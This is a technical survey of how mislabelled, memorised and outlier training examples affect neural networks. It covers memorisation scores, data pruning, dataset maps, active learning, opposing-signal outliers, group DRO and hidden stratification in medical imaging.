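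Changes in a network's answers during training give more information about which labels are wrong. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) tracked the margin, the network's score for the assigned label minus its highest score for any other label. Training on correctly labelled dogs keeps raising the network's "dog" score for the mislabelled picture, so the picture's margin stays low for most of training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) measured how evenly a network spreads its probability over the labels. The spread stayed high for mislabelled images of skin lesions, but it did not reliably separate them from difficult images with correct labels.

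The margin method works because other examples show what the right label is. If a dataset contains only one picture of its kind, the other examples may not show whether its label is correct.

### The long-tail argument

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gave a theoretical reason to fit such examples anyway. Feldman models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. Rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data in a long-tailed distribution. Feldman assumes that a classifier often can't do well on a subpopulation until it has trained on an example from it.

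A training set of n examples will contain many singletons, each the only example of its subpopulation. Fitting a singleton helps if its subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, because more examples of it are likely to appear in use, but has almost no benefit if the subpopulation is far rarer. A learner can't tell from one example how common the subpopulation is, so it can't fit only the useful singletons.

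When all labels are correct, Feldman proved that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons misclassified

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. A subpopulation appears exactly once in n training examples with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once.

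For example, take 10,000 training examples and ten equally common classes. Suppose that 80% of the data come from common subpopulations and the rest from two kinds of rare ones:

| | Rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Share of all data | 10% | 10% |
| Expected singletons in training | 368 | 990 |
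| Share of future data from the same subpopulations | 3.7% | 0.1% |

If a classifier ignored all 1,358 singletons and guessed on future data from their subpopulations, it would get 90% of that data wrong, which would add 3.4 percentage points to its error. Nearly all of that increase comes from the 368 singletons from rare subpopulations. If the tail contained only the extremely rare subpopulations, ignoring their singletons would add less than 0.1 points.

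Feldman gives an example with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, failing to fit these examples raises the error about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

The argument also applies to wrong labels. Label noise multiplies the added error from not fitting a singleton by a confidence margin, which is the probability that its label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If these are 60% and 10%, the factor is 0.5, and fitting the label is still the best policy even though 40% of such labels are wrong. When many similar examples make the right label clear, memorising a wrong one is unnecessary and can be harmful.

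### Memorisation and influence scores

Feldman defined the memorisation score of training example i as the difference it makes to the network's accuracy on itself:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on i, trained without i]

"Correct" means agreeing with the assigned label, and the probabilities are over random choices in training, such as the initial parameters. The influence score replaces accuracy on i with accuracy on a test example j:

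infl(i, j) = Pr[correct on j, trained with i] − Pr[correct on j, trained without i]

If networks label a training photograph of an albino deer correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 15% of those that don't, its memorisation score is 0.80. If including it raises accuracy on a test photograph of another albino deer from 40% to 70%, its influence on that photograph is 0.30.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained each network on a random 70% of the data and used the same networks to score every example, because retraining many times without each example in turn would take millions of runs. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. About 1,400 of the ImageNet networks had trained on any given picture, and about 600 had not.

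About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The memorised examples therefore helped accuracy more than random ones did, even though the highest-scoring included mislabelled and highly ambiguous pictures as well as unusual ones.

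On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25. Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which one of these images had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image of the same class. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. As the long-tail theory predicts, almost the entire loss came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

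Some of the benefit of memorising training images comes from how people collected the data. Pairs of images with influence scores above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, although more than 80% of the scores were lower. New photographs from another source would probably contain fewer near-duplicates of the training images, so memorisation would help less.

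### Discarding high-loss examples

Wrong labels do reduce accuracy when there are many of them, and Sanyal and colleagues showed that memorising them can be especially harmful under distribution shift. *Beyond Loss Values* (2026) reports how a ResNet-18 network performed on CIFAR-10 after different methods had removed about 30% of the training images:

| Training images | Clean labels | Worst human labels | Half the labels randomly corrupted |
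|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95.6% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| Random images removed | 94.6% | 75.0% | 81.2% |
| High-loss images removed | 88.9% | 78.2% | 72.1% |
| Images with small gradients removed | 93.9% | 40.5% | 17.5% |

The human labels came from ordinary annotators, and "worst" means the researchers chose a wrong label for an image whenever an annotator had given one. The gradient for an image measures how strongly training on that image would change the network's parameters, so removing images with small gradients keeps the difficult and mislabelled ones.

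With clean labels, discarding high-loss images lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, compared with 1.0 for discarding images at random. With the worst human labels, it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, compared with 3.3 for random removal. But it did not beat training on all the images in any of the eight label conditions tested, and it was much worse than random removal when half the labels were randomly corrupted. One possible reason is that wrong labels no longer produce a high loss once the network has begun to fit them.

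Some methods change the loss instead of deleting examples. Ordinary training minimises −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the given label. The slope of this loss is −1/p, or −2 at p = 0.5 and −100 at p = 0.01, so training responds strongly to labels with low p. The losses proposed in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) remove or reverse the pressure to fit examples that are probably mislabelled. A correctly labelled photograph of an albino deer can also have a very low p, so it could lose its effect on training too.

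Feldman's confidence margin suggests when it is sensible to discard a picture with a suspect label. If a hundred similar pictures are labeled "dog" and one is labeled "deer", the odd label is probably wrong, and deleting that picture loses little because the others remain. If no other picture resembles the suspect one, its label may be worth keeping even if it has only a 40% chance of being right, as long as each of the nine other labels is less likely. Deleting the picture could remove the only evidence of a rare case. This reasoning assumes that labeling errors are random, but an annotator who consistently mistakes one species for another can give many similar pictures the same wrong label.

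A developer can also keep a suspect image and discard only its label. In one experiment from *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025), small classifiers trained on a network's internal features scored 83.2% on OOD data when they used all the noisy labels. Treating the suspect images as unlabelled raised this to 85.2%. If there are few suspect images, a person can check their labels instead.

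Removing bad examples after training may not undo their effect. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tested networks that had learned a spurious pattern from a small number of examples. After another 70 passes of training without those examples, the networks relied on the pattern about as much as before.

### Data pruning

Data pruning reduces a training set to save computation. It often removes easy examples, whereas a filter for wrong labels tends to remove hard ones. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analysed a simple linear classifier and found that which examples to keep depends on how much data there is. With plenty of data, keeping the hard examples works better, because they show more precisely where the boundary between classes lies and the easy ones are redundant. With little data, keeping the easy examples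 works better, because the classifier has not yet learned the basic pattern. A deep network trained on CIFAR-10 behaved the same way. On ImageNet, keeping the 80% of images with the highest memorisation scores gave about the same accuracy as keeping all of them.

However, the hardest examples are a mixed group. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), dropping the highest-scoring examples improved accuracy when the researchers pruned 60% of the data, but not when they pruned 50%. A given number of bad labels makes up a larger share of a smaller training set. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of the data or less.

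Pruning training data can also remove rare or difficult cases with little effect on average accuracy. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested a method that ranks examples by how much the network's confidence in their labels fluctuates during training. With one network on CIFAR-100, this method had arguably the best average accuracy of those tested, but it removed some classes entirely when it kept 10% of the data. Removing images at random within each class, while keeping more from classes with high error rates, gave much better accuracy on the worst class. *RCAP* (2026) notes that leading methods that prune repeatedly during training still do not account for accuracy on the worst group.

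*Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) points out that pruning causes distribution shift, because the remaining inputs no longer follow the original distribution. Importance weighting can correct for this only if some examples of each kind remain.

### Memorisation under distribution shift

The long-tail theory assumes that fitting one example improves predictions on others from its subpopulation. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studied a case where this fails. In its simulation, which it compares to cows on grass and camels on sand, 90% of training examples had the usual background, and the background was easier to learn than the animal. With only these two features, the classifier first relied on the background and then switched to the animal to fit the exceptions. When the researchers added random features unique to each example, the classifier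 used these to memorise the exceptions and kept relying on the background. It fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new exceptions.

Whether memorisation helps therefore depends on which features the network uses. A white coat can help it recognise another albino deer, but a speck of dust on one photograph of a cow on sand can't help it with other photographs of cows on sand.

Bayat and colleagues found signs of the same problem in Waterbirds, where most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land. Birds on the unusual background had higher estimated memorisation scores than the others. The researchers lowered these scores with a training method that gives more weight to examples a network would misclassify if they were left out of its training. The method also raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 66.4% to 88.1%. But it also changes how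 much weight each group gets, so the improvement can't be credited to reduced memorisation alone.

Deleting the exceptions would not solve the problem, because every remaining photograph would then fit the background rule. A data filter could realistically do this. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared pruning methods on ten datasets with known spurious correlations. Scores based on how a network learns each example were often high for the exceptions, so a filter that discards high-scoring examples would remove many of them. Scores based on distances between image features carried less of this risk on realistic datasets.

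Keeping the difficult examples did not reliably make the classifiers robust either, even when it weakened the spurious correlation in the training set. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) had predicted that difficult examples would help on out-of-distribution data, because easy ones contain more shortcuts, but did not test this prediction. Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on different selected subsets could have similar average accuracy but differ greatly in accuracy on the worst group.

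Memorising rare features can still help a model classify combinations of them that never appeared in training, according to *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025). *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses memorisation to find examples that could correct a biased training set. Exact memorisation scores take so much computation that it estimates them from each example's average loss over training, but this loss can also be high for a mislabelled picture.

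## What happens when outliers in the training data form groups?

Groups of related outliers can waste a labelling budget, because some methods for choosing which examples to label keep picking outliers that the model can't learn. These groups can also push a network's parameters back and forth during training. Reasonable evidence supports both effects, but few of the experiments measured accuracy under distribution shift.

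### Dataset maps

A common tool for finding hard groups is the dataset map, introduced in *Dataset Cartography* (2020) by Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues. It plots each training example by two numbers. Let p_e be the probability that the model gives to the example's assigned label after pass e through the training data, with E passes in total. Then

confidence μ = (1/E) Σ p_e
variability σ = √((1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)²)

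Here are three imaginary examples over five passes:

| Region of the map | Probability of the assigned label | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some examples and retrained the model, those examples moved towards the hard region. That region is therefore a sensible place to look for labelling errors, but it also contains useful examples. On out-of-distribution test data, models trained on only the hardest third of a dataset often matched or beat models trained on all of it.

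### Active learning for questions about pictures

In active learning, a model helps choose which examples people label. It trains on a small labelled set and then scores a large unlabelled pool. People label the highest-scoring examples, the model trains again, and the cycle repeats. If this works, the model reaches a given accuracy with fewer labels than it would need if examples were chosen at random. Active learning had worked well for tasks such as recognising digits and sorting text by topic.

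Karamcheti and colleagues tested active learning on visual question answering, where a model gets a picture and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list. They used two large datasets, VQA-2 (400,000 questions written by people) and GQA (900,000 synthetic questions). They also made two small datasets from VQA-2's questions about sports and food, with 20 possible answers each, to check that the long list of answers wasn't the problem. The five models ranged from logistic regression to LXMERT, a transformer pretrained on images and text. The researchers used the datasets' existing labels instead of asking human annotators for new ones.

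The methods scored examples in three ways:

- **Uncertainty** methods choose questions on which the model's best answer has a low probability, or on which the entropy H = −Σ p ln p of its answers is high.
- **Disagreement**, in a method called BALD, uses several runs of the network with random parts switched off. The score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. If all the runs split evenly between two answers, the score is 0. If half are certain of one answer and half of the other, it is ln 2, or about 0.69.
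- **Diversity** methods choose examples that are far from the labelled ones, comparing the pictures, the questions or both.

The paper's eight methods include random choice. None of the other seven reliably beat it, and some did worse. The best result was a slight advantage for one uncertainty method with one model on the small datasets. The overall finding was the same for starting sets ranging from 5% to 50% of the pool. However, when half of VQA-2 was already labelled, adding the other 200,000 labels raised accuracy by only 2 points, so no method could have gained much there.

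To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and drew a dataset map. About 25% to 30% of VQA-2's examples had low confidence and low variability, far too many for labelling errors to explain. Active learning selected many examples with confidence below 0.25 early on, and moved to easier ones only when these began to run out. Random sampling selected the low-confidence examples in proportion to their share of the pool.

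Suppose 30% of the examples in a pool are unlearnable. If we label 1,000 examples chosen at random, about 700 will be learnable. If we use a method that picks unlearnable examples 70% of the time, only about 300 will be learnable, so each of those would have to be as useful as about 2.3 randomly chosen learnable examples for the method to match random choice.

Karamcheti and colleagues then inspected 100 random hard examples from each large dataset, and all of them fell into recognisable groups. In VQA-2, the questions required reading text in the picture or using outside knowledge, such as what a car's badge stands for. In GQA, the questions had several valid answers or required multiple steps. The researchers called these groups collective outliers.

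Finally, they removed the examples with the lowest product of confidence and variability and repeated the experiment. With half the pool removed, random choice needed up to two to three times as many labels as active learning. Active learning's advantage was smaller with 25% removed and smaller still with 10%.

### Did the groups cause the failure?

The steady improvement is good evidence that something in the removed examples had made active learning perform worse, but weaker evidence that collective outliers were responsible. The hard region contained at most 30% of VQA-2, so at least 40% of the removed half came from elsewhere on the map.

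The filter can also remove very easy examples. An example with a confidence of 0.99 and a variability of 0.005 has a product of about 0.005, roughly the same as the hard example in the table above. The removed half was therefore a mixture of easy and hard examples. Removing the easy ones would probably help random choice most, because they are redundant, so their removal is unlikely to explain the result.

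Removing examples according to a model's own difficulty scores is also somewhat circular. A method that seeks out uncertain examples should do better once the examples that stay uncertain are removed, whether or not they form groups. To show that grouping matters, the researchers would have needed to compare related hard examples with equally hard but unrelated ones. They also don't report inspecting easy examples in the same way, and some of those may involve reading text too. For instance, a model can often answer "stop" to a question about a road sign without reading it.

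The study measured how efficiently models learned, not how accurate they were under distribution shift. Removing questions about text could speed up learning but leave a model that performs poorly for users who mostly ask about labels and signs. Karamcheti and colleagues describe the removal as an analytical tool, not a remedy. It couldn't reduce labelling in practice, because drawing the map requires a label for every example in the pool.

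Later methods are designed to avoid outliers without such a map. *Active Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) groups similar images into clusters, giving more weight to those the model is uncertain about, and labels an example from each cluster. A lone uncertain outlier has little influence because the many ordinary images around it largely determine the cluster's centre. This method worked better than picking the most uncertain image in each cluster. But it might not avoid collective outliers, since a large, dense group of unlearnable images could form its own cluster.

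### A follow-up on language inference

Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar study on text and included a shifted test set. The task is to decide whether one passage implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. The pool contained 20,000 examples from each of three datasets, SNLI, ANLI and WANLI. The language model RoBERTa-large started with 500 labelled examples and received 500 more in each of seven rounds. They used a fourth dataset, MNLI, only for out-of-distribution (OOD) testing.

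None of the three active methods consistently beat random choice. The researchers then removed the quarter of each dataset with the lowest product of confidence and variability. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, and on the test examples from all four datasets that a separate map put in the lowest confidence band:

| Method | MNLI, full pool | MNLI, quarter removed | Hardest test examples, full pool | Hardest test examples, quarter removed |
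|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 74.4% | 74.2% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| Uncertainty (entropy) | 75.6% | 77.8% | 18.8% | 17.7% |
| Disagreement (BALD) | 74.3% | 75.8% | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| Diversity | 76.6% | 74.6% | 16.4% | 14.8% |

Removal helped the uncertainty and disagreement methods on the OOD data, as in the visual study. MNLI scores typically varied by 1 to 2.5 points between runs, so the only clear advantage over random choice was the entropy method's 3.6 points after removal. All four methods did slightly worse on the hardest test examples, which a single average over the test set would not have shown.

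Snijders and colleagues also trained models without active learning on 4,000 examples chosen by difficulty. "Impossible" examples had a confidence of up to 0.25, and hard ones had a confidence between 0.25 and 0.5.

| Training examples | SNLI | WANLI | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and medium | 86.0% | 68.3% | 76.2% | 36.9% |
| Easy, medium and hard | 85.0% | 68.2% | 75.5% | 37.8% |
| Medium and hard | 76.3% | 63.6% | 69.8% | 39.1% |
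| All four levels | 79.1% | 64.5% | 73.5% | 38.4% |
| Hard and impossible | 33.6% | 45.9% | 32.7% | 34.0% |

The paper concludes that training on harder data improves results on harder tests, provided the impossible examples are left out. This conclusion relies partly on an arithmetic error. The paper reports that the mixture of medium and hard examples averages 54.5% on ANLI and WANLI, but the two scores average 51.3%, which is lower than the 52.6% from easy and medium examples. The benefit appears only on ANLI, where it is about two points.

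Models trained on hard and impossible examples did little better than guessing on three of the four tests, although *Dataset Cartography* had found that training on the hardest third of a dataset could be enough. The amount of data may explain the difference. A third of a large dataset is far more than 4,000 examples and includes many that are only moderately difficult. Sorscher and colleagues found that keeping hard examples works well when data are plentiful and badly when they are scarce.

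The examples were also impossible for different reasons. Those from SNLI and WANLI more often had wrong labels or no clear answer. In one, both passages describe a skier on the edge of a ramp. The model answered that the first implies the second, but the label was "neither". Impossible examples from ANLI more often required real skill, such as working out from a birth date that a baseball player isn't in his forties. A filter based on confidence and variability removes both kinds.

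### Do current models still fail on these groups?

At least one of the groups that Karamcheti and colleagues found, questions that require reading text in a picture, has probably shrunk a lot since 2021. In *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), researchers gave two Qwen3-VL models each picture along with the output of separate text-reading software. The extra text did not improve the models' answers on the main measure. According to the paper, the most likely reason is that strong vision-language models already read much of the text themselves, so the software mostly added errors and repetition. The problem is not fully solved, however, as *VISTA-Bench* (2026) still found a gap between models' performance on text shown as an image and on the same text supplied as characters.

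Outside knowledge should also be less of an obstacle for models trained on web-scale data. But questions with several valid answers will remain outliers until somebody changes the labels or the scoring. If a shelf holds a vase and a clock, for example, a model with better vision still can't determine which one the annotator wrote down.

Current models have hard groups of their own. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the top models solved 99.3% to 100% of the groups of easy prompts at least once, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. When a model did not always solve a group, one prompt was usually responsible, and it was often the same prompt for models from different companies. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models on visual reasoning tasks. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Some agreement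 is expected because a task is often difficult in only one way.

In an example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and three other current models were each asked three times where a person was looking, and every time they answered that the person was looking at the viewer. The person's head faced the viewer, but the eyes were turned to the left. *HumanSightBench* presents this as an illustration and makes no claim about how common such errors are. None of these tests repeats the 2021 experiment, so they don't show whether groups that are hard for current models would disrupt active learning in the same way.

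### Outliers with opposing signals

A group of outliers may disrupt a network's training even if the network eventually learns the group. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tracked its loss on every training image. At a given step, they picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most. These images formed pairs of groups, and the two groups in each pair shared a strong feature but had different labels. For example, one group showed planes against a bright blue sky, and its counterpart showed other objects against a similar sky.

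Early in training, the network can't distinguish a bird from a plane by its shape, but it can detect blue sky. Among images with blue sky, relying more on "sky means plane" lowers the loss on planes and raises it on other objects. The two groups therefore push the parameters in opposite directions, which is why Rosenfeld and Risteski call such features opposing signals.

A simplified version shows how this can make training unstable. Let w be how strongly the network links sky to planes, and let a be the size of its internal response to sky. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−aw)) on planes with sky and ln(1 + e^(aw)) on other objects with sky. If the two groups are equally common, their average loss is lowest at w = 0, where their opposing pushes cancel out. If together they make up a share s of the training set, and the other images don't depend on w, the curvature of the overall loss at that point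 is

λ = s a² / 4

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. With a learning rate (step size) of η, one step multiplies a small error in w by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. For example, with s = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.1 when a = 60, so the error quickly shrinks. When a = 100, the multiplier is −1.5, so the error grows by half at each step and keeps changing sign. Training tends to strengthen useful features, so a can grow until ηλ exceeds 2.

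At first, the problem is barely visible in the overall loss. When aw = 1, the loss is 0.31 on the planes and 1.31 on the other objects, and when aw = −1 the values swap. But since these images are only 1% of the data, the overall loss is 0.0012 higher than at w = 0. In Rosenfeld and Risteski's experiments, the swings continued to grow until the overall loss jumped. The network then either relied less on the feature or moved to a different region of parameter settings.

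They tested this account by giving the network a plain sky-coloured image. As predicted, the probability of "plane" swung from one training step to the next, while the network's internal response to the colour first grew and then slowly declined. When they trained another network with a very small learning rate, the probability didn't swing and the response kept growing. Overshooting may therefore help a network stop relying on a spurious correlation such as the one between sky and planes. Nagarajan and colleagues' formula for cows and camels assumes continuous training, so it omits this effect.

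Rosenfeld and Risteski selected the images with the largest rises and falls in loss, so their losses had necessarily just moved in opposite directions. The more informative findings are that the images share an obvious feature and that the images' losses keep alternating afterwards, since the selection method guarantees neither. Rosenfeld and Risteski separated the groups by eye and offer no formal definition of an outlier. They found similar pairs in other image networks and in a language model, where a colon could come before either "the" or a new line. The pattern was less regular when each training step used a small random batch, as is usual in practice. They also proved that opposing signals can increase curvature in a simplified two-layer network, but did not prove that this produces the swings. They present the causal link in real networks as a conjecture.

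Opposition between examples isn't limited to a few outliers. Rosenfeld and Risteski found that the loss rose on about half of all training images at every step. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how far such changes cancel out in language models, using

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

where Δℓ_i is the change in loss on word or word fragment i. If the loss falls by 1.0 on one word and rises by 0.9 on another, D is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.95. Early in training, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which by itself made overall progress ten times slower. Larger models suffered less from this slowdown.

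### Related outliers compared with scattered ones

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) compared related outliers with equally extreme unrelated ones in small image networks, a comparison the visual question answering study lacked. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, they trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks using 10,000 images, and turned 50 of them into outliers by changing their pixel values. In one version, they moved the outliers along a single line, cars in one direction and trucks in the other. In another, they moved each outlier the same distance in its own random direction.

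When ηλ reached 2, the point at which overshooting begins, the researchers split each training run into two copies. They halved the learning rate in one copy, which temporarily stopped the overshooting, and left it unchanged in the other. With outliers along a single line, the copy with the unchanged rate learned the outliers faster but made slower progress on typical images and on those near the boundary between the classes. With scattered outliers, this trade-off largely disappeared, and the outliers' influence on the most sharply curved direction of the loss fell by a factor of about ten. To produce the trade-off, the outliers had to push the parameters in a common direction as well as lie far from the other data.

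The effect of overshooting also depended on the loss. With squared error, overshooting helped with both the displaced images and ordinary images with wrong labels. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it helped only with the mislabelled images, because the network soon classified the displaced ones with high confidence and they stopped influencing training. The trade-off also appeared in other kinds of network, but weakened as the number of classes grew.

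Kwag and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on unfamiliar data, this time with images of cats and dogs. When they moved the training outliers much farther from the other images, the copy that kept its learning rate had a lower loss on test images far along the same line. It had no such advantage when they moved the outliers a shorter distance. Each result comes from a single run. The test images were also unfamiliar in the same way as the training outliers, so there is no evidence yet that the benefit extends to other kinds of shift.

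## Why can average accuracy hide failure on a group?

Average accuracy counts each group in proportion to its size, so a classifier can fail on a small group and still score well overall. If researchers know the groups, they can train the classifier to do better on whichever one it handles worst. If they don't, a neglected group is hard to distinguish from mislabeled examples, because networks tend to have a high loss on both.

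### Worst-group accuracy and Waterbirds

Suppose group g makes up a share s_g of the test data, and the classifier has an accuracy of a_g on it. Then

average accuracy = Σ s_g a_g
worst-group accuracy = min a_g

where the sum and the minimum run over all the groups. The shares affect the average but not the minimum.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study this problem. They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. The accuracies in this table are imaginary:

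| Group | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 60% |

With these proportions, average accuracy is 96.9%. If half of each kind of bird appeared on each background, as in the Waterbirds test set, the average would fall to 86.7%. The classifier's accuracy on each group would be unchanged, so its worst-group accuracy would still be 60%.

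The real results were similar. Sagawa and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with the test groups weighted as in the training set, but only 60.0% on the worst group. They also trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. Its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, which is worse than guessing. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, so they had fitted the rare examples without learning much that applied to new ones.

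### Group DRO

Where ERM minimises the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. A network with a low loss on its worst group has a low loss on any mixture of the groups, because an average can't exceed its largest term.

An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group was currently worst, which could be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues gave each group a weight w_g that changes gradually. The weights start equal, and each training step works as follows:

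1. Choose a group g at random, draw an example from it and calculate the loss ℓ.
2. Multiply w_g by exp(η_w ℓ), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the parameters to θ − η_θ w_g ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss.

The step sizes η_w and η_θ control how fast the weights and parameters change. Suppose two groups have steady losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and η_w = 0.1. After the algorithm has drawn 20 examples from each, the second group's weight is e² ≈ 7.4 times the first's, so the weights are 0.12 and 0.88. If the second group's loss then falls below the first's, weight starts to shift back to the first group. Sagawa and colleagues proved that this procedure converges when the loss is convex, but the loss of a deep network is not.

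### Why group DRO needs regularisation

A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has a training loss near zero on every group. Both the average loss and the highest group loss are then nearly minimised, so group DRO has little left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. In one method, they penalised large parameters with a term λ‖θ‖², raising λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In the other, they stopped training early, after a single pass through the images.

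| Dataset and training | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" states that group DRO brought no improvement under the usual settings, but its results show a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds. Regularisation lowered ERM's accuracy on the worst group because a network that can't fit every example gets the lowest average loss by misclassifying examples from the smallest groups. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy on the worst group was 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

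Small groups are also easier to overfit. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is its number of training examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the waterbirds. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

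A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. In a wider search over settings, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO's 91.4%. On MultiNLI (also known as MNLI), a language-inference dataset where words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, equal sampling scored 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%. Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, so it can't give a hard small group more weight than an easy one.

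Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though the labels don't have to be perfect. One CelebA test replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9%.

### Groups that nobody labelled

In medical images, the failing group often has no label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subsets of a class that can affect a model's performance.

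Their most worrying case is pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung, which doctors commonly treat by inserting a chest drain. An existing model had an overall AUC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, where AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the test cases had drains, the overall AUC mostly reflected patients who were already being treated, rather than untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal.

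The group a classifier fails on doesn't have to be rare. On a set of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal class, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Joint disease is harder to see than hardware, and only 60% of joint-disease cases were originally labelled abnormal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden groups. Experts can list and label likely subtypes in advance, but may leave one out. They can also inspect a model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may miss the pattern. Finally, an algorithm can cluster the images by the network's internal features and look for clusters with many errors. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the limb X-rays, clustering barely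 separated the known subtypes.

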